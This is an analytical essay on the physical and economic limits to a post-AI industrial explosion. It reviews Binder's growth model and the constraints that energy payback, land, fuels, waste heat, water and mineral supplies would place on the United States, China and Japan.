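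To model delays, Binder multiplies the equipment that each industry needs by a factor that rises with both the delay and the growth rate, then solves the equation repeatedly until the answer stops changing. He assumes a six-month delay for structures, because builders add materials gradually and a factory that takes a year to build ties them up for about six months on average. Some economists worry about power plants that take four years to build, which would mean an average delay of two years. If every structure had a two-year delay, and equipment had a delay of about five weeks, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.48 per year, a doubling time of 1.4 years.

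Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later, and in the round-the-clock case consumption cuts the growth rate almost in half. He thinks competition between firms and between governments could push saving higher.

### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser international data. After he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures looked distorted, the average growth rate was 0.54 a year, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. If the gap between France and Germany were real, French output would double relative to German output every 2.4 years. But the rate for the United States is 0.54 in these data and 0.61 in the detailed American tables, so some of the differences between countries probably come from how statisticians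 group industries.

The comparison leaves out China. Binder told a reader that he could not find reliable Chinese data but would expect a somewhat faster rate there, because Chinese production uses more labour and less equipment. We can't tell from his results whether China or the United States would grow faster once both had automated.

### Why electricity comes last

The United States does not yet have the mix of industries that grows fastest, which economists call a turnpike. Binder models the transition to it with a simpler table of 71 industries, in which an imaginary planner decides each year what to build while households keep their present consumption. Over a long period, the best way to reach any final goal is to move to the turnpike first, stay on it, and switch production to the goal near the end.

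Machinery and metals double within months, since the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and gas utilities are the slowest of the important industries to double. They are already large, which leaves less slack to redirect, and they need a lot of equipment per dollar of output. Binder treats them as the best single guide to the size of the whole economy, because every industry uses energy.

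With factories on their present hours and no construction delays, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 1.9 years later. Running factories round the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years. If the economy also saves at most half its output and new equipment takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Binder summarises the path as about four years for electricity generation to double and another two for it to double again.

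With a lower saving rate of 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster. Dismantling existing buildings for parts gains a few months at most.

Even on the four-year path, American power plants would have to raise their annual output by an average of about 1,100 TWh each year, about nine times their increase in 2025 and more than twice China's increase that year.

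The first doubling may therefore matter more to a contest between countries than the growth rate that follows. China, with more electricity and a much larger industrial sector, would probably have less rebuilding to do. A country that was a year ahead in AI but had to rebuild its industry could lose that lead before its output first doubled. Binder's model covers only one economy, so it does not test this.

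### Faster recipes

The 2017 recipes reflect the cost of employing people. Binder expects considerably faster growth once producers can change the recipes. He estimates how much faster using only methods that manufacturers have used at some point.

He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll services and driver's cabs. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, assuming that regulatory delays disappear and construction matches the fastest times on record.

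Producers could also bring average factories closer to the best ones, use more robot labour and less specialised equipment, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy soon becomes so large that the machine adds little to total output. With all of these changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 a year, which doubles output in six and a half months.

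Allowing older production methods also raises the calculated growth rate. The rate Binder calculates from American input–output tables has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers saved on labour by installing more equipment. Robots would make labour cheap again, which would make some old methods preferable. For 97 industries whose products he could compare across the decades, Binder used the model to select the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Together with most of the other changes, this gives a growth rate of between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months.

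Some of these gains are poorly supported, because the limits on how cheaply producers could build equipment are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not measurements. Delays also reduce growth more when growth is fast. If equipment takes a year to start working, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 1 a year grows at 0.57, and doubling its efficiency raises that only to 0.85.

Binder did not recalculate depletion for the new recipes, which use different materials from the 2017 ones. Miners would also have only a third as long to open each deposit if the economy doubled every four months instead of every year, so the fastest estimates are the least informative about natural inputs.

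### Energy payback time as a speed limit

If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if a fleet of these panels put all its output into making more panels, it could grow by at most a tenth each day, doubling in about a week. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time.

In the economy of power plants and machinery makers, the first entry of T is the payback time of power, 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.63 a year. The actual rate is lower, 0.385 a year, because the machinery makers need equipment too.

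Binder finds much the same payback time using real input–output tables. He models an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's large solar farms, with robots doing the work and factories running round the clock. The payback time for power is then 1.57 years, which caps growth at 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole grows at 0.48 a year, doubling every 1.4 years. With today's mostly fossil-fuelled supply, the same economy would grow at 1.15 a year, because the payback time for power plants is about a month. If energy were free, growth would reach only about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

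Manufacturers build today's solar panels to survive 25 years outdoors, so the panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Binder asks how light a solar power system could be if it had to last only one year. He describes a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It would hold two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

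The factories that make the film, cables and batteries take energy to build as well, and when growth is fast they have little time to repay it. Binder estimates the full payback time in days as

10.4 + 154·g

where g is the daily growth rate. If the system grows as fast as its payback time allows, g is 0.054 and energy supply doubles every 13 days. Delays in construction and supply raise that to 16. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the figure before delays would be 32 days.

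Industry has not yet deployed these perovskite cells at scale, and Binder worked out the design with Claude's help. He also points out that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar film and might hold growth back more. The calculation shows that known physics would allow energy supply to double within weeks, but not that a whole economy could double that fast.

Short-lived equipment would let the country's economy grow faster, but it would also give foreign suppliers more leverage. If a supplier withheld a material used in 25-year panels, the existing fleet would lose about 4% of its capacity a year, whereas a fleet of one-year panels would be gone within twelve months.

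### The storage assumption

A reader criticised Binder's first estimate for including only four hours of storage, which the reader considered far too little for a reliable solar supply. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive. At projected 2030 costs, his figures give a doubling time of 1.0 year for an economy powered by solar without storage and 1.5 years with four hours of batteries. If each further four hours added the same amount, the doubling time with twelve hours would be about 2.6 years.

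The one-year design uses iron–air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. Binder's energy figures imply about twelve hours of storage, which covers a night but not a week of cloud. The design also depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. With simpler catalysts, the batteries would return about 50% of the energy put into them instead of 55%, a small loss.

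### Robot doubling times

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect automation of physical work to start later and proceed more slowly than automation of office work and research. Data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, and software avoids many of the difficulties of working with real objects. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists their estimate among those consistent with a doubling time of about a year under full automation.

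Binder also compares his results with a 2025 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, which based its estimates on the supply of robot parts. Epoch found that established types of robot had doubled in number every 10 to 16 months. It thought production could plausibly reach 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. In Binder's model, the stock of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, and then doubles about once a year.

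The agreement is encouraging, since Epoch and Binder used different evidence. But robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, so they can multiply from a tiny base without much strain on other industries. Powering them is harder. Binder assumes that each robot draws about one kilowatt, so 20 million running all day would use about 175 TWh a year, or 4% of American generation in 2025, and 300 million would use about 60%.

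### Chips

One commenter suspected that the main obstacle would be the most advanced semiconductors, and doubted that chipmakers could double their output every year with current technology. Binder, replying as djbinder, distinguished how fast output can grow from today's factories from how fast it could grow once the economy had the best mixture of industries. His first calculation addresses growth with the best mixture, and there he saw little reason for chips to be the obstacle, because they are a small part of the equipment the economy needs and chipmakers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity.

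The commenter was not persuaded that spending could overcome the difficulty of expanding such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit after several doublings, if not at the first. According to another comment, older chip designs would be much easier to make in quantity than the most advanced ones, which depend on a special printing process called extreme ultraviolet lithography.

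Binder conceded that he had not studied the question in detail, and that his tables might not show a chip shortage within a larger industry. The 71-industry table he used for the transition combines chips with other electronics. He also assumed that AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. He accepted that needing a thousand times more could slow growth considerably, though he expected costs to fall soon.

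His argument from cost is the weaker part of the reply. If chips take a small share of spending, an economy can easily afford them, but that does not show how quickly chipmakers can build factories. Like the builders of power plants, chipmakers would have to start building years ahead for a much larger economy, and their suppliers would have to expand before that.

### Imports and small materials

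The results also depend on the assumption that machines can do every task. In an accounting study of American growth, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would still have improved, but the tasks they didn't do would have held back the rest. Binder replies, much as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that if one task in twenty still needed people, workers freed from the other tasks could do it until output had grown twentyfold.

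Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and the work also provides very little information about foreign supplies. Binder calculates the maximum growth rate as if the country did not trade. His model of the transition keeps present trade but assumes that every additional unit is produced at home. If a country imports all 100 tonnes of a metal it uses and its needs double three times, the model assumes that 100 tonnes still come from abroad and 700 come from domestic mines and refineries that do not yet exist.

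The calculation assumes that a fast-growing country would not depend on foreign suppliers, so it can't test whether that is true. The assumption could make the estimate too low or too high. Imports might speed up the first doubling, when electricity and equipment are scarce at home, while the lack of a refinery could slow it.

Measuring inputs in dollars can also understate the effect of a shortage. Suppose each dollar of machinery in the economy of power plants and machinery makers also needs a tenth of a cent's worth of some metal. If the metal's price rose tenfold, the growth rate would fall only from 0.384 to 0.377. But if nothing could replace the metal and its supply grew by 5% a year, machinery output could not grow faster than that for long, and each doubling would take 14 years.

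Input–output tables do not distinguish cheap inputs that are easy to expand from those that are not. Even Binder's detailed test of mining costs puts iron, gold, silver and other ores in a single row. He expects producers to economise on scarce materials or switch to cheaper ones, and given enough time they usually would. But a year might not be enough for an input like gallium, whose supply depends on how much aluminium is refined.

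## Physical accounts of energy, land and water inside one country

Binder's tables give the speed of each doubling but no quantities of land, oil or water, so they can't show how many doublings a country's resources allow. That depends on how much of each input the country has compared with what it uses now. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the time until steady growth reaches a resource ceiling as k/r, where r is the growth rate. For sunlight, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present use, so twice as much available sunlight allows only one more doubling. That doubling takes about 25 years at the 2025 growth rate of American electricity generation, and one year in an economy that doubles annually.

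### Sunlight on a country's own land

The electricity a country could make from sunlight is the product of its land area, the share covered by panels, the strength of the sunlight and the efficiency of the panels. The World Bank's *Global Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country* (2020) gives the average daily output of a typical large solar plant per kilowatt of panels, after losses to heat, dirt and wiring. Plants in the United States and China average between 3.5 and 4.5 kilowatt-hours, and plants in Japan less than 3.5. The figures below use 4 for the United States and China and 3.4 for Japan.

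A kilowatt of panels at 20% efficiency covers five square metres, so a square kilometre holds 200,000 kilowatts. At a yield of 4 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt per day, it produces 0.292 TWh a year. The United States has about 9.15 million square kilometres of land, which would produce 2.7 million TWh a year if panels covered all of it, or 600 times the country's present generation. China has slightly more land but uses far more electricity. Japan has 365,000 square kilometres. According to Low-Carbon Power's *10% of global electricity is generated from Solar in 2025/2026*, solar supplies 99.6 TWh of Japan's electricity, or 10.6%, so the total is about 940 TWh.

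| Land under panels | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 times present use (2.6 doublings) | 2.6 times (1.4) | about equal to present use (0) |
| 10% | 60 times (5.9) | 26 times (4.7) | 10 times (3.3) |
| All | 600 times (9.2) | 260 times (8.0) | 96 times (6.6) |

The United States has 25 times as much land as Japan, which by itself would give it room for 4.6 more doublings. But Japan also uses much less electricity, so the difference is only about 2.6 doublings. Taiwan has a tenth of Japan's land and uses a little under a third as much electricity, so it has room for one and a half fewer doublings than Japan.

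Land area matters more to competition between countries than these numbers of doublings suggest. With solar panels on a tenth of their land, the United States and China would each generate about 270,000 TWh a year, although China now generates 2.4 times as much as the United States. Japan would generate about 9,000 TWh, less than China does today. In the growth models with a fixed input, the ratio of two countries' outputs likewise moves from its starting value towards the ratio of their endowments of that input.

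The table overstates the number of possible doublings for several reasons. Solar farms leave gaps between rows so that panels don't shade one another. The World Bank includes those gaps when it calculates that solar farms on about 0.1% of Mexico's territory could generate the country's roughly 270 TWh a year. That is about 0.14 TWh per square kilometre, around two-fifths of what unbroken panels would yield there, and it lowers every figure in the table by about 1.3 doublings. Binder estimates that replacing fuels with electricity would raise electricity demand by 42%, which removes another half a doubling. Storage removes about the same amount if half the power passes through batteries that return 55% of it. Solar farms on a tenth of the land would then allow about 3.7 doublings in the United States, 2.4 in China and one in Japan.

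Seasons would lower the figures further for northern countries. In Germany, solar output in the best month is more than four times that in the worst, so a similar country would have to build enough panels for December or find another source for the winter. Raising panel efficiency to 46%, the theoretical limit for the two-layer cells in Binder's film design, would add only 1.2 doublings.

### Farms, forests and homes

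Covering a tenth of the land with solar farms would be much harder in some countries than in others. Japan is about two-thirds forest and has roughly 43,000 square kilometres of farmland. Solar farms on a tenth of the country would need 36,500 square kilometres, which would take most of the farmland unless Japan cleared forest on steep ground. Japan already imports more than 60% of its calories, so using farmland this way would make it less dependent on foreign fuel but more dependent on foreign food. It could also build at sea, where it controls a zone about twelve times its land area, but that would cost more.

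A tenth of the land in the United States is equal in area to about a third of its pasture and rangeland. American farmers grow maize for ethanol on more than 100,000 square kilometres, and solar farms on that land alone would generate about 12,000 TWh a year, nearly three times current US electricity generation. China protects about 1.2 million square kilometres of cropland by law, but it also has over a million square kilometres of desert and gravel plain.

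The World Bank sorts land by how hard it would be to use for solar power. It first excludes steep terrain, dense forest, cities, large bodies of water and places more than 25 kilometres from any settlement. It then excludes cropland and nature reserves, which it treats as a less strict limit. Some crops can grow beneath raised panels, and the panels can be removed later, whereas a cleared forest takes far longer to restore.

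The remoteness rule would matter least to an automated economy. The World Bank excludes remote, empty land because it lacks infrastructure, workers and customers, but robots could build the infrastructure and do the work, and factories could move close to the power. That would make the deserts of western China available for solar power. The best sunlight in the United States is also in dry country. The Star (2023) reports that the United States ranks only 90th in average solar yield, but that parts of its South-West compare with high-scoring areas elsewhere.

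### Coal, gas and oil

Unlike sunlight, fuels are depleted by use. Binder's estimate for oil starts from the world's capital stock, meaning all its buildings, machines and infrastructure. Producers have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and he estimates that they could recover another 1,500 billion. He also estimates that about a third of past consumption, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock, while the rest went to vehicles, heating and other daily uses.

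Building a second copy would take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion including what people burn during construction. So the remaining oil would cover one more copy and perhaps part of another. An economy five times the present size would need at least 2,500 billion. Nachtrieb and Smith use an International Energy Agency count of 6,160 billion barrels, but four times as much oil allows only about two more doublings.

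Gas would allow more growth. Each copy of the capital stock would take about 75 trillion cubic metres, and about 790 trillion remain, so gas could support an economy around ten times the size of today's. Coal could support dozens of copies, but Binder adds that burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

These are world totals, and countries' shares differ widely. The rough figures below are the reserves each government reports divided by what its economy now burns. The figures in brackets are how many years the reserves would last if use doubled every year.

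| Reserves in years of present use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 550 (9) | about 45 (5.5) |
| Gas | about 18 (4) | about 16 (4) |
| Oil | about 6 (3) | about 5 (2.5) |

Japan has almost no fuel of its own. The United States has more than ten times as many years of coal left as China, mainly because China burns about twelve times as much each year. The two countries are closer in years of oil left. The United States produces far more oil than China, but it is also using up its reserves quickly.

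If the United States and China each hold about a fifth of the world's capital stock, either would need 140 to 200 billion barrels of oil to build a copy of its own stock. American reserves are about 46 billion barrels and Chinese reserves about 28 billion, so neither country could build a copy from its reserves alone. The United States could probably build one or two copies from all the oil it could recover with today's technology, regardless of price.

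Binder's oil limit applies to today's production methods. Electric vehicles need no petrol, and companies in China and South Africa already make liquid fuel from coal. These substitutes would most help countries with coal or plenty of sunlight, while Japan would have to buy both the oil and its substitutes.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power needs little land, which makes it attractive to a densely populated country. A one-gigawatt reactor generates about 8 TWh a year on a few square kilometres, while a solar farm in Japan would need nearly 80 to generate as much. The reactor uses only about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so an importing country could stockpile several years' supply in case a foreign supplier cut it off.

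If today's reactor designs supplied all of the world's electricity, uranium resources would last about 16 years, or four if generation also doubled every year. Nachtrieb and Smith list 10.7 million tonnes of resources and 59,000 tonnes of annual use, which is about 180 years' worth, but reactors now supply only about 9% of the world's electricity. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, would extract many times more energy from each tonne, though few countries have built them.

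Construction time is the more immediate problem. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build, while Chinese builders often need five to seven. Doubling American electricity generation with nuclear power alone would require about 550 new one-gigawatt reactors, and the country now has 94 reactors. Binder chose solar over nuclear for his fast-growing design because reactors are large projects with long delays.

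Fusion would remove the fuel limit, though no company yet sells fusion power. It would burn deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, which is present in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in the oceans holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. If energy use doubled every year, this would last about 35 years, but waste heat would stop the growth long before the deuterium ran out.

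### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. If people release more heat, the surface warms until the Earth radiates enough to match. The physicist Thomas Murphy extended the historical growth of energy use, about tenfold per century, into the future. *The outer limits* (2022) recounts his result that the heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He offers this as proof that such growth must stop, not as a forecast.

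Tenfold growth per century for 400 years amounts to about thirteen doublings, which would take about thirteen years at one doubling a year. Murphy's blog post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011) puts the growth of American energy use since 1650 at about 2.9% a year, or about fifteen doublings by the time he wrote. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that energy growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, which is at most about fourteen doublings.

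Serious warming would come much earlier. The world uses about 630 exajoules of energy a year, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. After six doublings this would be 2.5 watts, which would add about as much heating as all the carbon dioxide people have put in the air, on top of the heating from that carbon dioxide. If only US energy use grew, it would take between eight and nine doublings to reach the same point.

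This calculation is for energy from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, which adds heat the planet would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, though they add some heat where they are darker than the sand beneath them. Balbi and Lingam find that their limit applies whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet itself, so switching to sunlight does not remove the limit if energy use keeps growing.

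In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar use sunlight to estimate how many robots the Earth could support. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet. If 5% of that powered humanoid robots as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each, it could run 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number built so far. Reaching that number would take thirty doublings of robots but only about nine doublings of world energy use, because today's robots use almost none. With the one-kilowatt robots Binder assumes, the number falls to 10¹³. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy and heat to limit the number of robots before raw materials do.

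Natural scientists and economists have long disagreed about whether a ceiling on energy use also limits economic growth. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) builds a common framework for the dispute. Murphy accepts that lawyers and bankers use little energy for what they earn, but thinks the demand for physical resources can only shrink so far. An economy that mainly builds machines would have less room to grow through such low-energy work.

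Unlike land and coal, the limit on waste heat belongs to no single country. The leading country's reactors would warm every country, including those that had hardly grown, and would leave less room for others to release heat they might want to release later. The limit therefore favours whichever country grows first, unless others can force it to stop.

### Water

The United States withdrew about 445 cubic kilometres of water in 2015. Power stations took 41% of it, irrigation 37%, and industry with its own supply about 5%. Power stations return nearly all of their cooling water to rivers and the sea, but irrigation uses up more than half of the water it takes. Data centres evaporated only about 0.07 cubic kilometres on site in 2023, though they can still strain a small town's water supply.

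Rain and snow renew about 3,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year in the United States and 2,800 in China, which withdraws about 590. Japan renews about 430 and withdraws about 80. If withdrawals rose in step with output, they would equal the whole renewable flow after two or three doublings, before almost any limit on sunlight was reached. They would probably rise much more slowly, because most of the water goes to farms and cooling, and robots don't need food.

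The amount of water needed for cooling depends on the power source. A reactor with cooling towers evaporates about 2.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour. If reactors supplied the first American doubling, they would evaporate 11 cubic kilometres a year, rising by the third doubling to about 78, roughly three-quarters of what irrigated crops now use up. Solar panels need very little water, mostly for cleaning. Coastal reactors can use seawater, and inland plants can use air cooling with some loss of efficiency.

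A large chip plant uses about 14 million cubic metres of very pure water a year, which is little for a country but a lot for a single valley. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigation on more than 70,000 hectares of farmland to protect supplies for homes and industry, and compensated the farmers. A government that can divert water from farms has a large reserve for its factories, but using it means losing some food production.

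Desalination caps the price of water in a country with a coast. Modern plants push seawater through a membrane. They use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water and usually charge between 50 cents and a dollar for it. A coastal factory would not pay much more than that for river water, since it could buy desalinated water instead. The chip plant's water bill would be at most about $14 million a year, which is trivial for a plant costing more than $10 billion. A reactor that evaporated only desalinated water would use less than 1% of its electricity to make it.

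Desalination can't cap the price of water for grain farmers, because the water needed to grow a crop would cost more than the crop is worth. A kilogram of wheat takes more than a cubic metre of water and sells for about 20 to 25 cents. A dry country would do better to import the wheat, which is another way of importing water. The cap is also higher inland, because pumping a cubic metre up 1,000 metres takes about 3.4 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as desalinating it, and pipelines add to the cost. Water is therefore a bigger obstacle for the interior of northern China than for Japan, where nearly all industry is close to the sea.

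Even where desalinated water is affordable, there may not be enough plants to produce it. The 78 cubic kilometres needed for reactor cooling would be about twice what all the world's desalination plants now produce in a year.

### Building speed, consent and cost

If solar farms supplied the first doubling of American electricity, they would cover about 36,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Belgium but only 0.4% of the country's land. Finishing in a year would mean building about 100 square kilometres a day. China's solar generation rose by about 330 TWh in 2025, and at that pace the American doubling would take more than 13 years. During those years, factories, power lines and the minerals for panels and cables would limit growth more than sunlight would.

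Land and water accounts also leave out what people will permit. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and has restarted fewer than half of them. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, although it has less room for solar farms than almost any other industrial economy. Landowners and local councils can refuse a solar farm or a power line, though a government in a race might override them.

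Differences in sunlight also explain little of the variation in what solar electricity costs. The World Bank found that solar yields in the sunniest country, Namibia, are only about twice those in the least sunny, Ireland. Yet its estimates of the cost of solar power in 2018 ranged from under 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to over 26. In Japan, Canada and Russia, where plants were expensive to build, power cost more than 15 cents even in the better locations. In most of China it cost 6 cents or less, although China's average yield is far from the highest. A country that builds cheaply can get more from modest sunlight than a sunnier country that builds slowly and at high cost.

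## Physical accounts of minerals: what is in the ground and who refines it

Solar power requires metals for panels, cables and batteries. Unlike sunlight, ore is not replenished, so miners who take the best ore first leave worse ore for later.

### Ore grade and copper

Ore grade is the share of metal in the rock. At a grade of 1%, miners process 100 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, and at 0.5% they process 200. Halving the grade doubles the ore they dig, haul and grind, and roughly doubles the energy and equipment they need. The later stages need the same energy and equipment per tonne of copper, because mills turn any copper ore into a concentrate that is about 30% metal before smelting. Binder cites a study of 34 metals in which halving the grade raised energy use across the whole supply chain by about half. The energy used in mining and milling alone can more than double, because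 poor ores also need finer grinding.

Binder assumes that mining costs rise in proportion to the amount of rock mined. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. He therefore reasons that an economy twice today's size would need about twice as much copper in use.

| World economy | Copper mined to date (million tonnes) | Grade of ore being mined | Mining equipment per tonne (today = 1) |
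|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The first doubling looks manageable, since copper ore grades have already fallen from about 2% in 1900. The last row is doubtful, because conventional mills can't treat ore much below 0.2%, and Binder thinks his extrapolation probably breaks down there. The quantity of copper is also a problem. World reserves are about 980 million tonnes, and identified resources are about 2,100 million. By Binder's rule, the reserves would run out when the economy was 2.2 times its present size, and the identified resources at 3.6 times. Deposits that geologists expect but have not found bring the total to 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes, which would last until the economy was seven or eight times its present size, or about three doublings.

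Beyond that is what geologists call the mineralogical barrier, at around 0.1% copper. Above this grade, copper forms grains of its own minerals, which mills can separate from the rock. Below it, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the energy. Little copper occurs at grades between ore and common rock. One reader of Binder's work calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

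### Aluminium, iron and by-product metals

Binder expects aluminium to replace copper long before that. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger and heavier.

Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, but smelting it takes a lot of electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. If aluminium replaced all 800 million tonnes of copper in a second copy of the economy, smelting it would take about 6,000 terawatt-hours, as much as American power plants generate in sixteen months.

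Iron is also plentiful, and its poorest ores hold about half as much metal as its richest, so Binder expects the equipment needed per tonne to rise by at most 40% in an economy ten times today's size. Nickel is less favourable because only 1.7% of it lies in the richest tenth of the resource, compared with 15 to 20% for iron and zinc. He expects the equipment needed per tonne of nickel to be 2.5 times today's in an economy five times larger.

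The supply of a by-product metal depends more on the output of the metal it is produced with than on ore grade. By-product metals include gallium from bauxite, germanium from zinc and coal, tellurium from copper and lead, and cobalt from copper and nickel. Refiners often recover far less of a by-product than the ore contains. Bauxite holds roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the 450 million tonnes mined each year contain more than 20,000 tonnes of gallium, while world output is under 1,000 tonnes. Refiners could not recover all of it economically, but with more equipment they could probably produce several times as much gallium from the same bauxite.

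Replacing one metal can also make another scarcer. If builders switched from copper to aluminium, the supply of tellurium would fall. The leading US maker of cadmium-telluride solar panels, which needs tellurium, expected its domestic capacity to reach about 14 gigawatts a year in 2026, according to the US Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). Cobalt is less of a worry because lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain none, already have a large share of the market.

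### The rare-earth balance problem

Rare earth reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, over 200 times annual production. But each deposit contains the elements in fixed proportions that are quite different from those buyers want. Strong magnets need neodymium and praseodymium, and magnets that must work at high temperatures also need dysprosium, which makes up 2 to 4% of their mass.

Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Binder estimates that producers must mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths to get one tonne of dysprosium, so a tonne of heat-resistant magnets could require one to four tonnes of rare earths. If demand for magnets grew to five or ten times today's level, producers would have far more of the other rare earths than buyers wanted.

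Binder suggests that an automated economy would store or discard the surplus. The value of the magnets would then cover the cost of mining, but the country would still need a suitable deposit and a plant that can separate the elements. Ferrite magnets, made from an iron compound, contain no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

### Materials for a very large solar fleet

Binder also calculates how much of each element his one-year solar design would need, including for its cables and batteries. His smallest fleet would deliver 18 terawatts, about what the world uses now, and his largest would cover all land.

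| Element (million tonnes) | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land) | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 |
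| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 |

Caesium and iodine reserves run out before 100 terawatts, which is two and a half doublings from today. Producers could take iodine from seawater at a higher price, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. He writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, which holds if undiscovered deposits count. The 1,500 million tonnes of copper resources he lists would run out once panels covered little more than a quarter of the land.

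Annual supply is a tighter limit than reserves. Doubling US electricity generation once with this design would take about 45,000 tonnes of iodine, more than the world now produces in a year, and about 450,000 tonnes of copper, less than half of what American mines produce in a year.

Without recycling, replacing the panels every year would use up the iodine reserves in about four years, even if the fleet stayed at 18 terawatts.

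### What the United States and China import

USGS reports that in 2025 net imports covered more than half of US consumption for 54 nonfuel minerals, and all of it for 16. Among the critical minerals above the 50 percent mark, China was the leading supplier of eight and Canada of four. The United States still has deposits of lithium and rare earths, and in the mid-1990s it led the world in lithium production and mined nearly as much rare earth as China.

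Most of the Chinese shares below come from *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), published by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. The figures for aluminium and for lithium mining are approximate.

| Material | US net import reliance | Chinese reliance on foreign ore | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
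| Copper | 57% (refined) | about 60% | 8% | 47% |
| Aluminium | 60% | about 70% | about 20% (bauxite) | about 60% |
| Nickel | 41% | at least 74% | 2–8% | 31% |
| Cobalt | 79% | at least 89% | 2–8% | 76% |
| Lithium | over 50% | about 70% | about 20% | 74% |
| Graphite | 100% (natural) | net exporter | 80% | 94% (battery grade) |
| Rare earths | 67% | about 30% | 59% | 84% (magnet metals) |
| Gallium | 100% | net exporter | by-product | about 99% |

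The United States mines about 4% of the world's copper, about 12% of its rare earths and 1% or less of each of the other six minerals. It refines about 3% of the world's copper and very little of the rest. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) notes that no American plant has recovered new gallium since 1987. The 99% figure for China comes from Geopolitical Monitor.

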